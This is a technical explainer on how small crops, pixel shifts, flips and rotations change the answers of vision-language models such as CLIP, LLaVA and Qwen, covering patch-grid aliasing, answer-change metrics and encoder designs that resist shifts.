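# How cropping, mirroring and inverting images changes the labels that vision-language models assign

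## How these models label an image, and what counts as an error

A vision-language model takes an image and text and returns a label, a score or a written answer. People use these models to sort photographs, read documents and answer questions about a scene. The output can change when someone trims a few pixels from the border of a picture, mirrors it or turns it upside down. The new answer may be a mistake, or it may be correct because the altered picture shows something different. A count of changed answers does not distinguish between these cases. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at a label, and exact definitions of the alterations and the measures.

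### Two ways of choosing a label

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) divides the models into contrastive and generative ones. A contrastive model has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025, *CLIPure*). Training moved each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions.

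To label a picture, the user writes a list of candidate classes and puts each into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns every sentence into an embedding, and the software picks the class c whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding:

label = the c that maximises cos(z_image, z_c), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write the rule as an inner product, u · v, which gives the same ranking once every embedding has length 1. The wording of the sentence affects the scores, so Zhang and colleagues follow CLIP's developers and average each class's text embedding over 80 templates.

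This rule always returns one of the candidate labels, even when none of them fits. Given a photograph of a teapot and the candidates "cat" and "dog", CLIP will output one of the two. The image embedding can also change a good deal without changing the label, as long as the same candidate still scores highest.

A generative model, such as GPT-4o or one of the open LLaVA models, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has an image encoder (LLaVA uses CLIP's), a language model, and a module that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and the text so far. The software adds either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, then repeats the process. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) measured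 these probabilities directly in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* They asked models to list the animals in a drawing, supplied "I see a" as the start of the answer, and compared the probabilities of next tokens that begin "bird" or "duck" with those that begin "rabbit".

When a model answers in writing, the tester must decide how to extract a label from the answer. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) let the model respond to a multiple-choice question, then run an extractor that maps the response to one of the options. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) instead compute the log-probability of each option given the image and the question, and take the highest. Panagopoulou and colleagues do much the same with pairs of labels. In their illustration, "two faces" scores −7.8 and "a vase" scores −4.5, so the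 label is "a vase". Scoring the options avoids random sampling and badly formatted answers, but it forces a choice among phrases the model might never have written on its own. The two procedures may not agree on every image.

### From image file to patches

Many versions of CLIP take a square image of 224 pixels a side. The usual preparation resizes a picture until its shorter side measures 224 pixels, then cuts out the central square, so it crops any photograph that isn't square before the encoder processes it. For example, a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 299 by 224, and the centre crop then removes a quarter of its width.

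Some generative models cut a large image into tiles, encode each tile separately and add a small copy of the whole image for context. Others, such as Qwen2-VL, keep the image close to its original proportions and use more visual tokens for larger images.

The encoder then cuts its input into small square tiles called patches. An input of 224 pixels a side gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 pixels a side, or 7 × 7 = 49 patches of 32 pixels, the size used in another common version of CLIP. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes 336 pixels a side and uses 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576. A 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The encoder turns these into an embedding, adds information about the patch's place in the grid, and sends all the patches through a series of layers in which they exchange information. A contrastive model condenses the result into one embedding for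 the whole image. In LLaVA-style models, the language model receives the embeddings of the separate patches.

The alterations usually come before the resizing, so a small crop also zooms in slightly. Trimming 16 pixels from every side of the 640 by 480 photograph leaves an image of 608 by 448, which the software scales by 0.5 instead of 0.467. Everything in the picture comes out about 7 per cent larger, and the edges of objects fall in different places on the patch grid.

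### What each alteration does to a pixel

In an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, x is the column, counted from 0 at the left, and y is the row, counted from 0 at the top.

| Alteration | New position of the pixel at (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Crop that removes l columns on the left and t rows at the top | (x − l, y − t); pixels outside the new border disappear |
| Shift by a columns and b rows | (x + a, y + b) |
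| Horizontal flip | (W − 1 − x, y) |
| Vertical flip | (x, H − 1 − y) |
| 180-degree rotation | (W − 1 − x, H − 1 − y) |

Shifting an image leaves an empty strip along one edge, which the tester has to fill. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, wrap the image around, so that columns pushed off the left edge reappear on the right. This keeps every pixel but can create a visible seam.

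People say "upside down" for both a vertical flip and a 180-degree rotation. The rotation is the same as a vertical flip followed by a horizontal one. A reader can undo it by turning the page around, but a vertically flipped page stays mirrored at any angle. In a plain typeface, for example, a horizontal flip turns a lower-case b into a d, a vertical flip turns it into a p, and a 180-degree rotation turns it into a q.

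"Inversion" is even more confusing, because it can also refer to colours. Colour inversion leaves every pixel where it is and replaces each colour value v, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative. Saxena and colleagues list "invert" alongside their horizontal and vertical flips, but they use it to mean colour inversion, so their result for it doesn't apply to upside-down images. Inverting the colours lowered nine models' accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

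### Counting changes and counting errors

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. It captures only the net change, because images the model newly labels correctly offset those it newly labels incorrectly. The answer-change rate is the share of altered images for which the model's answer differs from its answer for the original, whether or not either answer is correct.

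Suppose a model labels 85 of 100 images correctly before an alteration and 80 after it. The accuracy drop is 5 points. If g images went from wrong to right, then 5 + g must have gone from right to wrong, and 5 + 2g crossed the line in one direction or the other. Only 15 images were wrong to begin with, so g lies between 0 and 15, and the number that crossed lies between 5 and 35. Where a question has more than two possible answers, some images may also move from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy misses entirely. (These cannot push the total past 35, which already takes in all 15 of the images that started out wrong.)

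Real results can be far above the lower end of such a range. Wani and colleagues counted the crossings for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice questions of SEEDBench. Under shifts, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, a net loss of only 76 out of 1,312 crossings. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that shifts hardly matter. Under rotation the counts were 390 and 262, so gains made up for about two thirds of the losses, compared with nearly nine tenths under shifts. This cancellation doesn't help someone who has a single picture to judge, because the answer can still depend on where the content sits in the frame.

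Many tests alter the same image several times, so they can also measure the share of images whose answer changed at least once. Wani and colleagues call this share "Image Vulnerability" and call the answer-change rate "Instance Flip Rate". The first can be much higher than the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each image, with changes ranging from small shifts to stray text written across the picture. On NaturalBench, a benchmark of questions about natural images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 7 per cent of the altered versions, but its answer changed at least once for 36 per cent of the images. For plain rescaling, which had only one version per image, both figures were 8 per cent.

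The share of images whose label changed at least once can only grow as testers add versions, so it means little without the number of versions. If changes occurred at random, a 7 per cent rate over 27 versions would change the label of about 86 per cent of images at least once. The actual figure was 36 per cent, which implies that the changes are concentrated in a minority of images, while the rest get the same label for every version.

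Saxena and colleagues define the worst case as the largest accuracy drop under any single setting, applied to every image. Of the 133 settings they tried, the worst lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMBench by 30.2 points. A harsher test would pick the most damaging setting for each image separately, and the drop would be at least as large.

Terms vary between papers. Wani and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues both use "flip rate" to describe changes in a model's answers, not flipped images. Wani and colleagues count every changed answer, while Saxena and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong.

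### When the right answer changes too

For many questions, the correct answer should change when the image is transformed, but each of these measures assumes that the original answer should stay the same. One NaturalBench question asks whether a turtle sculpture is facing left, and a horizontal flip reverses the correct answer. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, while flipping it vertically produces a mirror-image 9, which is not a proper digit. But if the image shows a whole house upside down, a person who notices this will still read the number on its door as 6. The correct answer for mirrored text is even less clear, because it depends on why someone is asking. Someone who asks what a reversed EXIT sign says probably wants "EXIT", while someone checking a printing plate wants to know that the letters run backwards.

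Saxena and colleagues alter the image but keep the question and answer key the same. If the question depends on left and right, they therefore count a correct description of the mirrored image as an error and an answer that ignores the flip as correct. Some of the accuracy drop under flips may therefore be correct behaviour scored as error. The answer-change rate has the same problem, because the answer to such a question should change when the image is mirrored.

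Rosenfeld and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to pick out the NaturalBench questions whose answers rotation would affect. The instructions listed positions in the frame, the direction something faces, and orderings such as "third from the right". Questions about a car's colour, or whether a cup is on a table, went into the other group. The researchers then rotated the images in steps of 30 degrees. The models' answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should. Many of the other answers also changed, and these are better evidence of a real weakness because rotation should not affect them.

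Claude sorted the questions from a list, without the pictures, so the sorting can be wrong when a question's text doesn't show whether orientation matters. For example, "What number is on the player's shirt?" seems independent of orientation, but a 6 looks like a 9 when the image is upside down. A sorting made for rotation also doesn't work for mirroring, since a right-handed tennis player still looks right-handed in an upside-down photograph but looks left-handed in a mirror image.

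### Figures with two right answers

The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other, with the duck's beak forming the rabbit's ears. The psychologist Joseph Jastrow published a version in 1899. Neither reading is wrong, and the one people report can depend on how the drawing is turned, so it is hard to call it an error if a model's answer changes with the orientation.

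In 2024, Panagopoulou and colleagues tested 12 models on 29 ambiguous figures. They made 121 versions of each figure by changing its brightness, tint, resolution and rotation, which gave 3,509 images in all. Most models were biased toward one reading, and this bias held when the colour or resolution changed. Rotation affected it much more, most of all in the CLIP models. But rewording the prompt or replacing a label with a synonym changed the results more than altering the image did.

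In September 2026 Takatsuki and colleagues rotated a well-known version of the duck-rabbit one degree at a time and recorded the probability that five LLaVA models assigned to each animal. With the drawing in its usual position, all five gave the duck the higher probability. A slight rotation was enough to make the rabbit more probable.

Models trained on the web may have absorbed what people write about a famous drawing, so the researchers generated 100 new drawings, each meant to look like a duck in one position and a rabbit after a quarter turn. They kept the 50 that a separate model, GPT-5-nano, named as intended at least four times out of five in both positions. Across nine models, the five from the LLaVA family and four others, the label switched between duck and rabbit at an identifiable angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 drawings. The curves for the remaining drawings were too unclear to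 identify an angle, which does not show that their labels never switch.

The control condition makes this persuasive. For each figure, the researchers also made a picture with a duck and a rabbit side by side and rotated it through the same angles. The duck stayed the preferred first answer at every angle. This suggests that rotation changes which reading the models favour when the drawing itself supports both, rather than simply pushing them towards the word "rabbit".

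The answers also showed little of the ambiguity. Near the angle where its preference switched, LLaVA-1.5-7B put only about 10 per cent of the probability on continuations that named more than one animal, compared with at least 98 per cent for the side-by-side pictures. Someone reading the answer sees "duck" or "rabbit", with no sign that the other was almost as likely. All nine models are small by current standards and several date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact angles probably don't apply to newer models.

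Ordinary photographs can also be ambiguous, though less so. A distant animal, for example, could be a dog or a fox. If a model's label switches between the two when the image is altered, the label is unstable, but the picture alone isn't enough to tell which answer is wrong.

### The same image, sent twice

A model can also give different answers for the same unaltered image. If the software draws tokens at random, two identical requests may produce different text. Rosenfeld and colleagues usually turn this sampling off, which is usually enough to make answers repeatable on one's own hardware. Answers from some models hosted online can still vary, because the server processes requests from many users in groups. The make-up of a group can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can determine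 which one is chosen. A provider may also update a model without changing its name.

A tester who runs the original image once and the altered image once cannot separate random variation between runs from the effect of the alteration. The problem is most severe when measuring the share of images whose label changed at least once. If alterations had no effect on a model, but it randomly gave a different answer to 1 per cent of repeated requests, about 24 per cent of images would appear to have changed at least once over 27 altered versions. In practice the figure would be lower, because the disagreements would be concentrated in images for which two labels are almost equally likely, but it would still be well above 1 per cent.

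The best safeguard against mistaking random variation in a model's answers for an effect of the alteration is to submit the unaltered image as many times as there are altered versions, and compute the same measure on both sets. Wani and colleagues average over four runs, but each run uses a different set of 3,500 images, so the spread between runs reflects the choice of images. Their scoring by option probabilities does at least avoid randomly sampled answers. The safeguard matters most for hosted models like GPT-4o, which changed its answer on 8 per cent of the shifted images that Rosenfeld and colleagues gave it. We would need to know how often GPT-4o's answers vary on the original images before attributing all of those changes to the shifts.

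## Small crops and shifts of a few pixels

Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left changes almost all the numbers that enter a vision-language model's first layer, though most people can't tell the two versions apart, even side by side.

### What a small shift does to the patches

If an encoder uses 16-pixel patches and the content of a picture moves 16 pixels to the right, every patch except those in a strip at the edge now holds exactly what its left-hand neighbour held before. For these patches, only the position information that the encoder adds to the content is different.

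If the content moves 2 pixels instead, each patch loses two of its 16 columns and takes in two from next door. The remaining seven eighths of its pixels are old ones in new places, and this matters because the encoder's first step is a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each place. If x is the list of a patch's 768 colour values, its embedding starts out as

e = Wx + b + p

where W is a table of learned weights, b is a constant and p encodes the patch's place in the grid. The 16-pixel shift keeps each x whole and pairs it with a different p. The 2-pixel shift leaves every p where it was and changes x in all 196 patches. The weights for the third column now multiply the pixels that used to be in the first. In a patch of clear sky this makes almost no difference, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, but in a patch with a thin line or a letter it can change the sum a good deal.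 Counting horizontal and vertical offsets together, only one shift in 256 (16 × 16) keeps the contents of the patches intact.

If a model shrinks a 1,024-pixel image to 224 pixels, a 2-pixel shift becomes a shift of 0.44 pixels. The software then computes each pixel from a slightly different blend of the original pixels, so their values change as well as their positions. If a model keeps images near their original size, the shift stays at roughly 2 pixels.

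A crop is more complicated than a shift because the resizing that follows also magnifies the picture. Cropping 16 pixels from each side of a 1,024-pixel image magnifies it by about 3 per cent. In a 224-pixel input, the centre stays in place, while a point 100 pixels from it moves outwards by about 3 pixels. No single shift could undo this, because the content moves across the patch grid by different amounts in different parts of the picture.

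One of the clearest signs that the patch grid affects models' answers comes from research on deliberate attacks. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) added faint noise to images, calculated to make a model answer wrongly, then shifted the images, wrapping the pixels around at the edges. In their example with LLaVA-1.5, which uses 14-pixel patches, a 3-pixel shift restored the correct answer but a 14-pixel shift did not. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, most shifts substantially weakened the attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, but shifts of exactly one or two patch widths weakened it much less. The noise works only when it lines up with particular weights inside the patch, and shifting by whole patches preserves that alignment.

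The same models' accuracy on clean images stayed comparatively stable whatever the shift, so the sharp contrast between 3 and 14 pixels applies to attacked images and may be much weaker for ordinary ones. But accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, as Wani and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-VL-2B showed.

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found effects of the patch grid without attacking the image. They drew six-by-six grids of coloured squares, varied the width of the squares, and asked models for the size of each grid. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy fell sharply at widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels, all multiples of its 16-pixel patch width. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dipped at multiples of 16, and that of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 dipped at multiples of 14. At these widths every patch lies inside a single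 square, so no patch contains an edge. At most other widths some edges fall inside patches, and the models count better.

GPT-4o showed no regular dips until the researchers placed the grids on a larger black canvas. They inferred from the spacing of the dips and a further test that GPT-4o first resizes every image to 512 pixels a side. Photographs almost never have all their edges on patch borders, so this kind of collapse should be rare outside artificial images. Still, the results show that the position of an edge relative to the patch borders can determine a model's answer, even in commercial models whose workings are secret.

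### Aliasing

This problem is called aliasing. When a fine pattern is sampled at widely spaced points, the result depends on where the points fall. For example, if an image has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, keeping every second column gives solid black, and starting one pixel later gives solid white. The usual remedy is to blur the image before dropping pixels, so that each remaining pixel contains some information about its neighbours.

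Researchers first found the problem in convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before patch-based encoders replaced them. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so many people assumed its output wouldn't depend on where an object was. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six such networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They made one fixed, single-pixel change to each image, rather than searching for a damaging one, and recorded whether the top label changed.

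How often a one-pixel shift changed the label depended heavily on how the images were prepared. When a random square was cropped from each image, as in training, moving the crop by one pixel changed the label on about 5 to 14 per cent of images for the networks reported. When the image was shrunk to 100 pixels and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label on up to about 30 per cent.

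This happens because these networks discard some positions from their intermediate results. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre. If the next layer keeps every second position, the response survives when the eye falls on an even pixel and disappears when it falls on an odd one. Later layers discard more positions. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, reduces the image by a factor of about 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only about one shift in 3,600.

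Blurring before each reduction helps less than one might expect. Azulay and Weiss give a small example, with a single dot that moves by one place:

| Step | Dot in fourth place | Dot in third place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
| Set values of 5 or less to zero | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) |

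After the blur and the thinning, both versions still add up to 8, so a network that summed the responses would give the same output for both. The final threshold wipes out one version but keeps the main value in the other. Neural networks need such steps because without them a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. But each one can bring the aliasing back. In the researchers' tests, networks with added blur still changed their label about 15 per cent of the time when the picture was much smaller than those in training.

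Training on randomly cropped images doesn't remove this sensitivity either, although it exposes the network to many shifted versions of the same photograph. Azulay and Weiss found that the networks had become stable under small shifts mainly for images like those in the training set. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, at a familiar size. For example, nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the test images most similar to the training images, but it changed the label of the least similar ones nearly 30 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had cropped both groups in the way used for training.

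A vision transformer, the patch-based encoder in CLIP and most current vision-language models, does most of its downsampling in one step. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting an image into 16-pixel patches and applying the same weights to each is mathematically the same as a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. The image isn't blurred first, so a shift of a few pixels can change the output. The encoder also adds a code for each patch's position, which is a second way the output depends on position.

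### Realistic one-pixel shifts

By the early 2020s, many researchers hoped that very large training sets would solve the problem without changes to the encoders. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested two models trained at that scale: OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions.

Many earlier tests had used wrap-around shifts, which no camera produces. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. To imitate this, Shifman and Weiss resized each image to 256 pixels a side, cut out a window 224 pixels a side, and moved the window. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stayed inside the window at every position, so the correct label never changed.

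A random one-pixel shift changed OpenCLIP's label on 5.6 per cent of the images. On 14.6 per cent, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it. With shifts of up to nine pixels, these figures rose to 9.5 and 34.7 per cent. Most of the effect of a random shift therefore appears at one pixel, which fits the explanation based on patches, because moving the image by one pixel already puts every colour value in a new place.

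They also looked at the embeddings directly. For each photograph they found the closest match among about 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether a shift changed the match. At least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it for 43 per cent of the images, and a randomly chosen one did for 18 per cent. This test is much more sensitive than labelling, because two pictures of golf balls can be almost equally close to a third. A changed match isn't a wrong label, but it could matter a great deal to someone who uses the embeddings to search for similar images.

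Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy by comparing each image with labelled example images instead of with text. The gaps between candidates may be wider or narrower with a list of class names, so the rate for text labels could be higher or lower than 14.6 per cent.

DINOv2 was more accurate than OpenCLIP and changed its label less often. At least one one-pixel shift changed the label for 6.6 per cent of images. Its closest match changed for 38 per cent, not far from OpenCLIP's figure. As the window slid across a picture of a golf ball, the probability DINOv2 gave to "golf ball" rose and fell steeply. In other examples the probability rose and fell in regular waves, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the non-overlapping patches.

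The average quality of DINOv2's output can still hold up well when images are shifted. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports results for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to each part of an image, using a simple classifier on top of DINOv2. The overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.762 on the original images and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift. An average over a whole dataset can hide changes in individual images, but this one shows that the shift did not broadly degrade the encoder's output.

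Shifman and Weiss also tested AFC, a convolutional network designed to give the same output for every wrap-around shift. Realistic one-pixel shifts still changed its label for 2.7 per cent of images and its closest match for about 10 per cent, the lowest rates among the unmodified models they tested. The mathematical guarantee holds only if every pixel stays in the picture, and a real shift brings in a new column of pixels.

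### Crops, padding and shifts in question answering

Generative models have the same problem, with an added stage in which a language model turns the patches into an answer. In the opening example of Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows two monarch butterflies. When the image is moved two pixels to the left, it answers "no", and other small shifts switch the answer back and forth. In this example the probabilities of "yes" and "no" swung widely from one shift to the next, so the changes in the answer were not just the result of small movements around 50 per cent.

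For the systematic test, the researchers made eight versions of each image by cropping or padding it by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels on every side, and eight more by shifting it left or right by the same distances. Padding adds a black border and makes the content slightly smaller, while cropping makes it slightly larger. The sideways shifts wrapped around, so the crops are the more natural test. The results on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that need different answers, were as follows, in per cent.

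| Model | Crop or pad: altered versions with a changed answer | Crop or pad: images changed at least once | Shift: altered versions with a changed answer | Shift: images changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 17 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 21 | 8 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 8 | 19 |
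| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The researchers tested the two commercial models on only the first 560 images, so the share of images whose answer changed at least once is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, and the differences from Qwen are too small to be meaningful. Some of the changes may also be random variation between requests, which Hu and colleagues found in commercial models even at the setting meant to prevent it. The open models had similar rates, and neither problem affects them because they ran on the full set without random sampling. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, except possibly InternVL, of which the researchers used more than one version, and newer models may change their answers less often.

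The oldest of them, LLaVA-1.5, had the lowest rates, but this is probably only weak evidence that it is a better model. It shrinks every image to 336 pixels a side, so a 16-pixel shift of a 1,024-pixel image becomes a shift of about 5 pixels in the encoder's input. A model can also be stable because it misses the details that separate one answer from another, and one that answered "yes" to everything would have a rate of zero in every column.

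On TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs, cropping or padding changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer in 13 per cent of altered versions, and the answer changed at least once for 24 per cent of images. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, the figures were 8 and 17 per cent, about the same as on NaturalBench. The researchers don't explain why the TextVQA figures are higher. Perhaps the lettering on signs and packaging in its photographs is often small and blurred, so a slight change in the pixels can change how the model reads a character, whereas documents have clean print.

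The type of question matters too. On SEEDBench, answers to counting and reading questions were the least stable. Shifts changed the answer at least once for 31 per cent of the images with counting questions, and crops or padding did so for 30 per cent. For questions about text, the figures were 31 and 35 per cent. For questions about the scene as a whole, such as what kind of place it shows, both figures were 14 per cent. This makes sense, because hundreds of patches help the model recognise a kitchen, while a count can depend on whether one small object at the back can be told apart from its neighbour.

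Some of the changed counts may be correct, however. A wrap-around shift can cut off part of a person at the left edge of a photograph and move it to the right edge, where it may look like part of another person. A crop of 16 pixels can remove an object that was barely in the frame. The researchers judge that cropping leaves the necessary content in place for the vast majority of images, which is surely right for a question like "Is the man wearing a grey suit?" but less certain for counting. Only a breakdown that excluded images with objects at the border would show how much of the 30 per cent is error.

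### The changes cluster on the same images

Changed answers are concentrated in a minority of images, both across all 27 alterations and with crops and padding alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changes its answer on 7 per cent of the cropped or padded versions. If these changes were independent across the eight versions of each image, 44 per cent of images (1 − 0.93⁸) would have at least one changed answer, but only 17 per cent do.

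The same figures show that, on average, around 40 per cent of answers changed for the affected images. Eight versions at a rate of 7 per cent make an average of 0.56 changed answers per image. Only 17 per cent of images had any changed answers, so those images averaged 0.56 / 0.17, or a little over three out of eight. The other 83 per cent had none, so the overall rate of 7 per cent describes hardly any individual image.

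Shifman and Weiss's results for OpenCLIP show the same pattern. An image can move by one pixel in eight directions, counting diagonals. If each shift independently changed the labels of 5.6 per cent of images, 37 per cent of images would change label at least once, but Shifman and Weiss observed only 14.6 per cent. An affected image therefore changed label in about three of the eight shifts on average, as in the other experiment. The two experiments used different models, alterations and tasks, so the close agreement in this number is probably a coincidence, but the clustering evidently isn't limited to one set-up.

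Because the changes cluster in a minority of images, repeating a query with a slightly different crop can help a user identify an unstable image. A changed answer marks the image as part of that minority, whose original answers are also less likely to be correct. An unchanged answer is less reassuring. About three in eight versions of an unstable image are affected, so one repeat would miss such an image more often than it caught it.

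### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss propose a repair that needs no retraining. If the software could always find the same smaller region in the original and the shifted image, the network would receive identical pixels both times and would have to give the same output. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works as follows:

1. Take every possible square crop of k by k pixels from an image of n by n.
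2. Give each crop a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
3. Keep the crops that score higher than all eight of their immediate neighbours, leaving out those at the edge of the image.
4. Pass the highest-scoring crop to the network and ignore the rest of the picture.

The score only has to be repeatable, so it doesn't need to find the object. One of the two scores tested multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, which is useless for recognising anything. A shifted image contains nearly all the same crops as the original, each with the same score, so the same crop is chosen unless the shift pushes it out of the picture or brings in a new crop at the border with a better score.

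This is easy to turn into a guarantee. Allow shifts of up to Δ pixels in any direction. Among all the shifted versions taken together there are (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (n − k + 1 − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that some shift changes the output is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

In the main experiments n was 224 and k was 140. For one-pixel shifts, the fraction in the inner brackets is 83/87, so at least 91 per cent of images are unaffected by any such shift. The measured results were better, because the network often gives the same label even when the chosen crop changes. With the random score, the share of images whose OpenCLIP label changed under some one-pixel shift fell from 14.6 to 2.1 per cent, and the share whose closest match changed fell from 43 to 5 per cent. Accuracy dropped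 from 69.3 to 67.8 per cent.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but the test was an easy one. A 140-pixel crop covers only 39 per cent of a 224-pixel image. Discarding the rest does little harm when the task is to name one large object in the middle, but it would make it very hard to count people in a crowd or read an invoice, the tasks on which generative models are least stable. Larger crops keep more of the picture but weaken the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method takes a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, as standard preparation does, but by their formula the guarantee for one-pixel shifts would then fall to 78 per cent.

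The guarantee also weakens quickly as shifts get larger. For shifts of up to nine pixels and the smaller crop, the formula guarantees only 42 per cent, and OpenCLIP's label still changed under some shift for 16 per cent of images (compared with 35 per cent without the method). The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, so it fails if someone shifts a large image before the software shrinks it, because the pixel values inside the crops are no longer identical. The method offers only consistency, so if the network mislabels the chosen crop, it will do so every time.

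### Encoders designed to withstand shifts

The more thorough approach is to change the encoder. Two groups did this by letting the image determine the position of the patch grid. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) compare the grid's possible starting positions and choose the one whose patches have the highest energy, a measure based on the size of their values. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) use a similar measure to move the input so that its strongest part lines up with the grid. When an image shifts, its best starting position shifts with it, so the encoder ends up with the same patches. This resembles crop selection, except that the encoder keeps the whole picture.

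Rojas-Gomez and colleagues report 100 per cent consistency for wrap-around shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A realistic shift instead brings new pixels in at the border, and these can change which starting position the method selects. The result also doesn't cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which resizing routinely produces.

Michaeli and Soudry tried to handle fractional shifts by removing aliasing from the whole encoder. They replaced the single 16-pixel jump with a series of smaller reductions, and before each one they filtered out detail too fine for the next stage. They took a similar approach to the steps that resemble the threshold in the dot example, and they dropped the position codes.

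That left attention, the operation by which patches exchange information. In the usual form, an encoder computes three tables from the patches, Q, K and V, with one row per patch, and uses Q and K to calculate a weight for every pair of patches. Michaeli and Soudry instead use a form that first computes KᵀV. Each entry of this product is a sum over all the patches:

(KᵀV)ᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kₙᵢ Vₙⱼ

If the image shifts by one patch and wraps around, the same terms are added in a different order, so the sum doesn't change. This has also been proved for shifts by part of a patch, provided that the earlier steps have prevented aliasing.

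They tested the design on ImageNet with two sizes of XCiT, an existing vision transformer that already used a suitable kind of attention. For the larger one, a random wrap-around shift left the label unchanged on 99.5 per cent of images, compared with 91.4 per cent for the original model. For half-pixel shifts, the figure rose from 89.8 to 99.4 per cent, while a version with an adaptive grid reached only 94.0 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0 to 81.8 per cent. When they looked for the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction, the original model labelled 70.9 per cent of images correctly under its worst shift, and the new one 81.3 per cent.

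So a transformer can be almost unaffected by shifts and just as accurate, at least on ImageNet. The new design also did better than the other encoders under realistic shifts, though its accuracy still fell as the maximum shift grew. The plain vision transformer, the type used in CLIP, lost the most accuracy when the crop window moved by whole pixels.

The main obstacle is the computation needed for training. Training took 487 hours on eight graphics processors instead of 69, largely because the filtering runs slowly on current hardware. The models were image classifiers with about 26 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet. Developers cannot add the design to a finished CLIP or Qwen encoder, because it changes the operations for which the existing weights were learned. They would have to train a new encoder on hundreds of millions of images or more, at perhaps several times the usual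 price. It is also unknown whether the gain in stability would persist once the encoder is connected to a language model.

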